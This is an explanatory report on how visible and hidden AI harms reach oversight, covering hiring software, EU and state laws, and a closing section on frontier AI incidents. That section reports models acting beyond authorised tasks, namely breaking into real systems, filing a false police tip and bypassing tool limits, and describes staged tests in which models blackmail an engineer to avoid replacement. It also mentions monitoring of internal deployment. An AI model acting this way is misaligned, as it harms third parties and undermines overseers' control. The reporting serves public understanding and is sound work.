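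Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, or may have used a loophole that lets it decide for itself whether its software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from violations.

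Two and a half years after New York City began enforcing its AI hiring law, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right office. The auditors also found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the department had found one problem. The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

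Candidates who never received a notice had little reason to complain, so two complaints from a city of more than eight million people don't show that almost nobody was harmed. The auditors found the 17 cases using only the companies' public websites, which suggests that even simple proactive checks would have uncovered far more cases than complaints did.

### What a lawsuit can force into the open

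AI hiring software can also be scrutinised through the courts, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the first broad American case to challenge it. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's platform to collect and manage job applications. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the platform handled over 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 and got none. Some rejections allegedly came within hours. He sued in February 2023.

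Mobley's record alone proves little. If every application had the average chance of an offer in 2024, about 7.6%, only one person in roughly 2,600 would get no offers from 100 applications. But chances vary a lot. With a 3% chance each time, one in 20 would get none, even without discrimination. To show discrimination, Mobley needs data about other applicants.

One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advert and the application, compares them, and shows the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs also say Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, which leads it to favour similar people. Workday denies this. It says its tools assess only qualifications, and that employers decide whether to switch the features on and whom to reject.

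Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the case to continue on disparate impact, a legal theory that covers neutral-looking practices with unequal effects. The plaintiffs must identify a practice and prove that it caused a significant disparity. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim. Workday had objected that this might mean notifying hundreds of millions of people. It put the number of rejected applications in the period at about 1.1 billion, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

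More than 15,000 people have since joined. Few of them would have known to complain without the notice ordered by the court. Local Law 144's notices are meant to inform job candidates in New York in the same way.

Getting evidence has been harder. In January 2026 the plaintiffs requested six more months, complaining that Workday's documents were late or incomplete, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers that week for having been "asleep at the wheel".

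In May 2026 another judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled on what Workday had to hand over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday could keep its bias tests secret because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. A company can therefore advertise that it tests for bias without showing anyone the results. Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, since the customers control it, though some of them had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce that it files with federal regulators. Workday screens its own applicants with the same tools, so the reports may show what it knew about the tools' effects.

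In June, Lin allowed claims under California law even if the applicant and the job are elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs the software from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also kept a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed with that view, but Lin rejected it. In July, in her most recent important decision, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends.

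The plaintiffs asked in September to represent all affected applicants as a class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the data in the case doesn't include applicants' ages. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and unanswered applications at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not.

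That last comparison covers only people who joined a lawsuit because employers had rejected them, and they would report rejections from both kinds of employer whether or not the software was biased. A comparison covering all applicants would be strong evidence. Workday makes a stronger point when it says that nobody has shown who received a score, though the applicants have little means of showing it. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

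After almost four years, the lawsuit has revealed how the features work, how many employers use them and how many applications pass through the platform. It hasn't yet produced a public figure for how often the software gives low grades to older applicants compared with younger ones. An audit under Local Law 144 wouldn't have produced one either, because the law requires results by sex and race but not by age. There has been little other litigation over such tools, and Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that, according to experts, many applicants don't know when employers use them.

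### Chatbot models as hidden screeners

Employers can also rank applicants without specialist software, by pasting their CVs into a general language model and asking for a score.

Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) tested five large language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. They generated about 361,000 CVs with random work experience, education and skills, and gave each one a random name that suggested a particular sex and race. Because the names were random, any consistent difference in scores had to come from them. Among equally qualified candidates, the models on average scored women higher than men, and Black men lower than white men. If an employer interviewed everyone above a set score, the bias would change a candidate's chances by roughly one to three percentage points.

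No single applicant could detect a difference that small, and neither could most recruiters. But among 100,000 applications from Black men, it could mean 1,000 to 3,000 fewer interviews.

The direction of the bias varies between studies. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), at the University of Washington, tested three models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. They favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and women's names in only 11%. These models work differently from a chatbot that assigns a score, which may explain why the results for women differ between studies. Employers therefore can't rely on an audit of a similar model and have to test the one they use.

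Researchers could run these tests without a leak or a court order because anyone can access the models, whereas the COMPAS formula remains secret. But the researchers had to guess the instructions and cut-off scores that employers use, and the models they tested are now old.

### Scrutiny before ChatGPT

Policing and hiring software was one of the main subjects of public debate about AI before 2022, so hidden systems are not always ignored. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The same year, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* that commercial software misidentified the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Santa Cruz banned predictive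 policing in 2020. After the murder of George Floyd that year, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to police. The recruiting firm HireVue dropped its analysis of candidates' faces after a complaint to federal regulators.

In these cases, opacity delayed public attention but did not prevent it. Broward County had used COMPAS for eight years before ProPublica's article, and Los Angeles had used PredPol's methods for about a decade before reporters saw the predictions. But these systems weren't completely hidden. People knew that police used facial recognition, and once the match behind a wrongful arrest became public, reporters had a person to write about.

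Access to records may explain why outsiders know more about policing than about hiring. Reporters were able to get the COMPAS scores by requesting them, because American police and courts have to answer public records requests, while private employers don't. The public learned about Amazon's failed hiring tool from people who had worked on it, and Mobley has had to sue for similar data.

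## The legislative record: chatbot rules and decision-system rules

Lawmakers, like reporters, were working on decision systems before ChatGPT came out. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, was first drafted to cover uses such as hiring, welfare and policing. Since then, rules on chatbots and generated images have moved quickly in Europe and the United States, while the EU and Colorado have postponed or cut back their main rules on decision systems. The drafts, votes and lobbying behind these changes help show how much of this difference comes from public attention.

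### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

In a February 2020 policy paper, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, called for strict rules for "high-risk" AI and said that recruitment software should always count as high-risk. The draft law followed in April 2021. An annex listed the high-risk uses, including grading exams, choosing whom to hire or fire, deciding who gets public benefits or credit, and assessing suspects and asylum seekers. Companies selling such systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and let a person oversee the results. For chatbots, the main duty was to tell people they were talking to a machine.

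The European Commission drafted the AI Act around systems whose outputs few people ever see, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim that visible harms set the agenda for oversight. The Dutch cabinet had resigned over the childcare benefits affair three months before the draft, but the Commission's plan was already a year old by then.

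The EU began drafting rules for general-purpose AI models before ChatGPT came out, though people often say ChatGPT forced it to add them. These models can do too many tasks for a list of uses to cover. France, which was chairing negotiations between the member governments, proposed text on general-purpose AI in May 2022. The governments adopted a joint position that included such rules on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for it to have had much influence. That position left most of the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed much fuller duties, and the general-purpose rules became one of the hardest disputes in the final talks. As with the US law on toxic waste sites after Love Canal, officials had noticed the problem first, and publicity then made it a priority.

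The finished Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, a year before companies with high-risk systems, even though the high-risk rules had been in the draft from the start.

### From Grok to a ban

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act to postpone the high-risk duties. The proposal contained no ban on sexual images. About six weeks later, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos the women had shared. Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

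| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Users and reporters describe Grok's images of women and children |
| 2 January 2026 | French ministers report the images to prosecutors |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tool in replies to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British regulator, opens a formal investigation |
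| 14 January | X says it will stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The Commission opens its own formal investigation |
| March | Member governments and the Parliament each back a ban |
| 7 May | Their negotiators agree on the text of the amendments |
| 16 June | The Parliament gives its final approval |
| 2 December | The ban starts to apply |

Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes the AI Act's ban on nudification apps as coming "in the wake of the Grok scandal". This fits the timing, since lawmakers agreed on a text a little over four months after the first reports. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. It applies to tools built to make such material, tools sold without reasonable safeguards against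 it, and people who use the tools to make it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the ban took effect on 2 December.

Apps that undress people in photos had existed since at least 2019, so Grok is close to a case where the kind of harm stays the same while its visibility changes. The test is imperfect, because Grok also made the harm much more common and the EU had already begun to address it. Grok's tool was free at first and sat next to the photos, and a 2024 directive required member states to criminalize sharing such images by June 2027. Still, the Commission left this ban out of its November proposal, and after a month of public images both the governments and the Parliament wanted it.

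### Two dates in one law

The amendments that created the ban also postponed the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the duties will now apply to uses such as employment, education and border control from 2 December 2027, exactly a year after the ban. They will apply to AI built into products such as lifts and toys from August 2028.

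| | Ban on sexual images | Duties for listed high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| First proposed for the AI Act | Early 2026 | April 2021 |
| Original start date | None | 2 August 2026 |
| Current start date | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| From proposal to start | Less than a year | More than six and a half years |

The Commission proposed the delay before the Grok scandal began, so the scandal can explain why the ban entered the package but not why the delay did. The visible harm therefore did not simply push the hidden ones aside. Public attention might still have mattered. If a welfare or hiring scandal had filled the news that January, the delay might have been harder to pass, but there is no way to test this.

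The comparison is also a little unfair, since a ban on one practice is easier to apply than a set of technical duties. A better comparison is with the Act's earlier bans, including those on some social scoring and on predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone. Those bans took effect in February 2025, six months after the Act came into force and long before anyone proposed the ban on sexual images. So the EU can act quickly on decision systems when it bans them outright, but it has been slow with the ones it wants to keep and make safer.

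The official reason for the delay is that technical standards aren't ready. A standard turns a vague duty, such as being accurate enough, into tests that a company can run. Agence Europe confirms that the standards were not yet available, and without a deal the duties would have started in August anyway. The missing standards explain part of the delay, but governments and companies also wanted a date they could plan around. The Commission first proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. The final law replaced this with a fixed date, so companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards arrive early.

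Industry pressure is easiest to trace in another part of the deal, which took machinery out of the Act's direct rules, as Germany had wanted. Arba Kokalari, the Parliament's lead negotiator, denied that this was a favour to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained. But industrial machines rarely score people, so the change is weak evidence of how industry pressure affected the rules for welfare or hiring software. Lawmakers also restored a duty for companies to register systems that fall within high-risk areas but that the companies consider exempt, which will make some hidden systems easier to find.

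Rules on visible outputs were also delayed. Companies whose image and text generators were already on the market got until 2 December 2026, four months longer than planned, to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial.

The final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Members could not vote for the ban without also voting for the delay, so the result doesn't show how much support each had. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the delay, but she thinks the high-risk duties demand too much. She complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right, the EU has only postponed its dispute over decision systems.

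### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's legislature made a similar pair of choices in a single session. In 2024 it had passed the first broad US law on AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and medical care. The law would have required companies to assess each system's impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature later postponed the law to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.

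The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes how the new law differs from the old one. The new law has no explicit duty of care, requires no impact assessments, and no longer makes companies report discrimination they discover to the state's attorney general. Instead, people get notice that software is involved in a decision and a further notice if the decision goes against them. They can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider. Companies must answer within 30 days, according to Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, the legislature's summary of the session.

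Colorado's new law still relies on affected people to notice problems, but it drops most of the active monitoring that the 2024 law required. The 2024 law would have made a lender whose model unfairly rejected people from certain postcodes look for that pattern and report it. Under the new law, a rejected borrower will learn that software played a part and can check whether it had her income right, but she won't see the pattern.

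Goodwin denies that the change amounts to deregulation, and has a point. The new law also covers simpler software, which might include a fixed rule like Robodebt's. It lowers the threshold for coverage to any software with more than a trivial influence on a decision, and it removes exemptions for banks. Companies can't use contracts to pass the blame for discrimination to one another, so some may test their systems anyway to protect themselves in court. It is uncertain which law would have prevented more harm, partly because the older one never took effect.

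In the same session, Colorado passed a chatbot law that protects minors from sexual content and requires measures to prevent suicide. It also restricted AI in psychotherapy. Bills on decision systems had mixed results. Lawmakers passed one on health insurers that use AI to review whether treatment is necessary. Polis vetoed another that would have stopped companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages. Three bills to limit police access to personal data, including location records from licence plate readers, failed.

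### Twelve chatbot laws and the deaths before them

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, often personal conversations with users. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

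All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Ten add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content and banning techniques that make a child emotionally dependent. Several forbid chatbots from posing as licensed therapists. Connecticut goes further than most by banning companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause certain harms.

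Several deaths preceded the chatbot rules. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after using chatbots made by Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died in 2024 after a long relationship with another of the company's chatbots, and his mother sued that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counts at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots. Character.AI settled several in January 2026, including those of the Peralta and Setzer families. A settlement does not determine whether the chatbot caused the death, which is hard to establish in any suicide.

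These cases influenced legislation, and the evidence goes beyond timing. Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, approached Colorado lawmakers to help design a bill. In California, State Senator Steve Padilla said that Adam Raine's death had brought the issue especially close to home, according to Tech Policy Press' *States step in where Congress stalls on AI safeguards for kids*. California's "Adam's Law", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies to submit to independent child safety audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The audits are a form of police-patrol oversight for chatbots, introduced as Colorado was removing a form of it for decision systems.

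Padilla introduced SB 243, California's first companion chatbot bill, in January 2025, three months after Setzer's mother sued and three months before Adam Raine died. Raine's death therefore can't have prompted the bill, though it may have helped it pass.

The deaths also show that a private chatbot harm can become visible because the chat log survives and a parent can read it to a committee. Juliana's family didn't know what the chatbots had written to her until police examined her phone.

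### Congress after Sydney

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, chatted for about two hours with the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. It called itself Sydney, an internal code name, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose published the conversation, and Microsoft soon limited the length of chats. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which criticizes alarm about AI, treats his column as a turning point in news coverage. Roose was shaken but otherwise unharmed, so the episode is a clear case of attention without much impact.

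In *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer* (Hendrix, 2023), published ten days after the column, former congressional staffer Anna Lenhart described how attention worked in Congress. She was discussing social media, privacy and competition, not Sydney, but her own career is relevant. She had worked on automated decision systems for federal agencies at IBM and expected to continue that work in Congress. Instead, she was soon helping with an investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google.

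Lenhart said that members of Congress respond to the people who phone them, and that those callers ask about inflation and healthcare. Technology, she said, is not a "kitchen table issue". She thought Congress needs a finished draft, support from its leaders and the White House, and "a catalyzing event" to pass a law. The Cambridge Analytica scandal was such an event, but nobody had a good privacy bill ready. This is one insider's view, but it closely matches Kingdon's theory of policy windows. It also suggests that Sydney led to no federal law because no constituent had lost anything, even though the strange conversation gave members of Congress something to talk about.

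Congress had draft bills on decision systems, but no event had drawn public attention to them. In March 2023 the *New York Times* reported that nobody had proposed a bill to protect people from AI's dangers (reprinted in part in Genetic Literacy Project, *Befuddled Congress struggles to understand let alone regulate AI*, 2023). Lenhart (2023) responded in *Federal AI Legislation* with a long list of bills from the previous two years. One was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies test systems used in important decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare, before and after putting them into use. Its sponsors had introduced the first version in 2019. The newspaper was mistaken because it judged Congress's interest in AI by its work on chatbots and overlooked years of work on scoring systems.

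These bills, which never passed, fit the view that hidden harms create too little pressure for legislation, but they are weak evidence for it. Most bills in Congress never become law, and Congress has also failed to pass general privacy and social media laws despite many scandals.

The events that prompted lawmakers to consider chatbot rules came later. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified to a Senate subcommittee (Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*). The next spring, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz proposed a bill that would require companies to offer family accounts that let parents control how their children use chatbots (Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). Congress hasn't passed a chatbot law, but it has acted on another visible AI output. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people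 without their consent, including AI-generated ones. One of the students targeted in the Westfield deepfake case campaigned for it.

### What happened to the bills

State legislatures introduced more bills on high-risk decision systems than on chatbots in 2025, even though the harm from decision systems is hidden. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies. Of these, 11.7% covered high-risk decision systems, 9.6% covered employment and 3.8% covered chatbots.

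The decision-system bills then stalled. Only five of those on high-risk systems advanced beyond one chamber, 19 never got past introduction, and no state enacted a new stand-alone law of this kind. Connecticut's Senate passed one such bill only after cutting it back from a broad framework to mostly transparency rules, and the bill still failed. Chatbots, by contrast, were among the subjects on which states most often passed laws. In 2025, the two kinds of bills therefore differed mainly in what happened after lawmakers had noticed the problem, which suggests that getting on the agenda was not the biggest obstacle for decision systems.

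The legislative agenda shifted in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) reports that there were 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early that year, and that lawmakers often linked them to high-profile incidents. The two counts may not use the same rules, but the increase is too large for that to explain it. Public attention seems to explain the surge in chatbot bills better than the failure of decision-system bills.

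### Cost, lobbying and pressure from Washington

Compliance cost helps explain the failures. A general law on decision systems draws many more opponents than a chatbot law because it affects every bank, hospital, landlord and employer that uses such systems, while a chatbot law mainly affects the companies that run chatbots. Polis was already urging the legislature to change the 2024 law when he signed it. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, came to agree that it was "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

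Lobbying alone can't explain the difference, because companies lobby on chatbot bills too. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described near-identical chatbot bills in six states. Most exempted chatbots built into another service, which could spare Google and Meta. The bills with the strictest limits on lawsuits left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general, so families could not sue under them. Google backed three of the bills and suggested changes to Hawaii's. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to other parts of the Hawaii bill, arguing that they could force companies to collect more data to check users' ages. Colorado, Hawaii and Idaho later enacted versions of their bills.

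NPR reports that some of the laws passed in 2026 will exempt most of the popular chatbots, so counting laws exaggerates how much protection chatbot users have gained. Companies seem to try to shape a bill when the public demands action, and can try to stop it when there is no such demand. Attention and lobbying would then be parts of the same explanation, but nobody has compared lobbying on the two kinds of bill closely enough to be sure.

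Federal pressure on the states was uneven. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. In it he criticised Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" by name, but said his proposed national law should not override state rules on child safety. This gave states a reason, unrelated to the visibility of the harm, to prefer chatbot bills. The order can't fully explain that preference, because bills on high-risk systems were already failing earlier in 2025 and Colorado had been trying to revise its law since 2024. Goodwin also notes that the administration's efforts haven't slowed state lawmaking on AI overall.

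Ease of drafting explains some of the rest. Disclosure rules and the EU's ban on sexual images are short. But Colorado and the EU both wrote and passed their decision-system rules, then had difficulty putting them into practice.

Who the victims are also matters. Chatbot laws mostly protect children, and Kristen Mathews, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, said that youth protection is "resonating most with people". Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, sees a familiar reflex to protect children from each new technology and warns against moral panic. Even without a moral panic, children are sympathetic victims, as the A-level students were, and a bill to protect them would probably attract support even if the harm were harder to see. We can't separate the effect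 of sympathy from the effect of visibility in the cases so far, because the best-known chatbot victims are young and their chat logs are public.

### Decision-system laws that did pass

Lawmakers have passed several narrower rules on decision systems. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that result in illegal discrimination, effective January 2026. Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025 to cover automated decisions with serious effects on consumers. Its 2026 AI law, one of the twelve that cover companion chatbots, was in addition to these rules, so the state didn't abandon decision systems when it took up chatbots. California's privacy agency has written regulations on automated decisions, and New Jersey has drafted some. A count of new AI laws would leave out the regulations and could easily leave out the amendments.

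California offers the closest comparison, because the same governor decided on both kinds of bill. On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, the companion chatbot law, and vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. He said he shared the concerns of the bill's author but found the rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Governing reported that lawmakers had narrowed the chatbot bill considerably and that it had lost some support as a result.

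The employment bill came back the next year as SB 947, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, 2026). From July 2027, a California employer can't fire or discipline someone based on software alone. If the employer relies mainly on software, a person must corroborate the result, and the employee must get a written notice. The employee can also ask for a description of the data used. Tobey and colleagues say no other state has such a ban. The definition of a decision system is broad enough to include ordinary statistical models, and the law covers public and private employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

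The successive versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show how lawmakers narrowed it to get it passed. An early draft let workers sue for damages themselves, but the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Workers would have received a copy of 12 months of their own data, but the final law gives them only a description of it. Lawmakers also removed the word "deactivation", the usual term for cutting a gig worker off from an app. This narrowing is to be expected if decision-system rules are costly and hard to write, and the chatbot bills were narrowed in a very similar way.

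The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), a powerful organisation, sponsored SB 947. Unions can help make harm to workers visible, as screenshots do for chatbot users, because they collect complaints, recognise patterns and bring them to lawmakers. Workers also notice when they are fired. Job applicants have no comparable organisation, and SB 947's rules on firing and discipline don't cover them.

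## Frontier AI risks that outsiders rarely see

Outsiders have much less evidence about problems with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, than about harms the public experiences directly. A union can collect complaints from dismissed workers, and a parent can read a chat log to a committee. But developers test frontier models and use them for their own work before anyone else can, so most of the evidence about what goes wrong is in company logs.

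### Who can observe what

Users can see a chatbot's bad answers. Mengesha and colleagues note that the people whose suicides led to lawsuits had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot before they died. A family that reads those messages still can't tell how many other users received similar replies, because only the company can search everyone's conversations.

Outside testers can measure what a model can do, and how often it does it, by running the same task many times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately left it connected to the internet, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went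 beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A single run would probably have shown nothing unusual. The institute published its findings in August, more than two months before Anthropic published its own analysis.

Testers see only the models they can access and the tasks they choose. They don't normally see internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, inside the company. One important form is using AI to build AI. A risk report from Anthropic lists automatic monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and of staff's use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A later Anthropic report considers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's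 systems. For example, if a model hid a flaw in the code that trains its successor, users would encounter the effects months later with no way to trace the cause.

Outsiders also can't test a model they have never heard of. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported in July 2026 that one of the models involved was an internal research model. Until Anthropic disclosed this, the public could not have known that the model could break into real systems, or that it had done so.

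Outsiders also rarely see near misses, because an event that injures nobody produces no complaint. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had been using its models without permission. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody stole the model or reached customers' data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The warning came from an outside tip, which shows that such events are usually, but not always, visible only to the developer.

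### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four groups of events that nobody outside the company had reported. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told each agency and the White House, and withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

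In the best documented event, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), which carries ABC News's account, explains that the model had been told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms, so the people who wrote the instructions share the blame with the model.

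The police department's website marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic found it after 72 days, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, and said the company must strengthen its safeguards so that its systems couldn't affect city systems without the city's knowledge.

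Detection took up almost nine-tenths of those 81 days. Even if Anthropic had called the police within an hour of finding the tip, the police would have learned of it ten weeks late. They had the submission in their records all along and found it once Anthropic told them what to look for, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Before Anthropic found the tip, it had passed recording but not detection or attribution, three of the six filters that keep harms out of incident databases. If the spam filter had let it through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and then blamed the tip on a hoaxer.

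Other lags have been longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The company found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the remaining case, from January. Staff found those transcripts in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material for an outside inspection by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

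Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 85 years of full-time work to read the flagged ones alone. But the search relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, which is a good reason for someone else to check it.

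The response to the October report was quick. Two days later, Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the incidents prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. By contrast, Robodebt's victims waited almost three years after the first headlines for the government to stop the scheme.

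News coverage mostly focused on the false homicide tip. ABC News and the Associated Press put it in their headlines, as did CBS News in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), although the same report described a model running commands on a server. The tip is much easier to picture because it involved a grieving family and a witness who never existed. Anthropic considered everything in the October report significantly less severe than the break-ins, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to the risk.

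### The blackmail test

Developers and researchers can also make a hidden risk visible by staging it in a test. The best-known example first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes the tests the company ran on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it that May. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with another model and was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said the replacement would share its values, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

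A follow-up that June, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In the main blackmail comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a blackmail message in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

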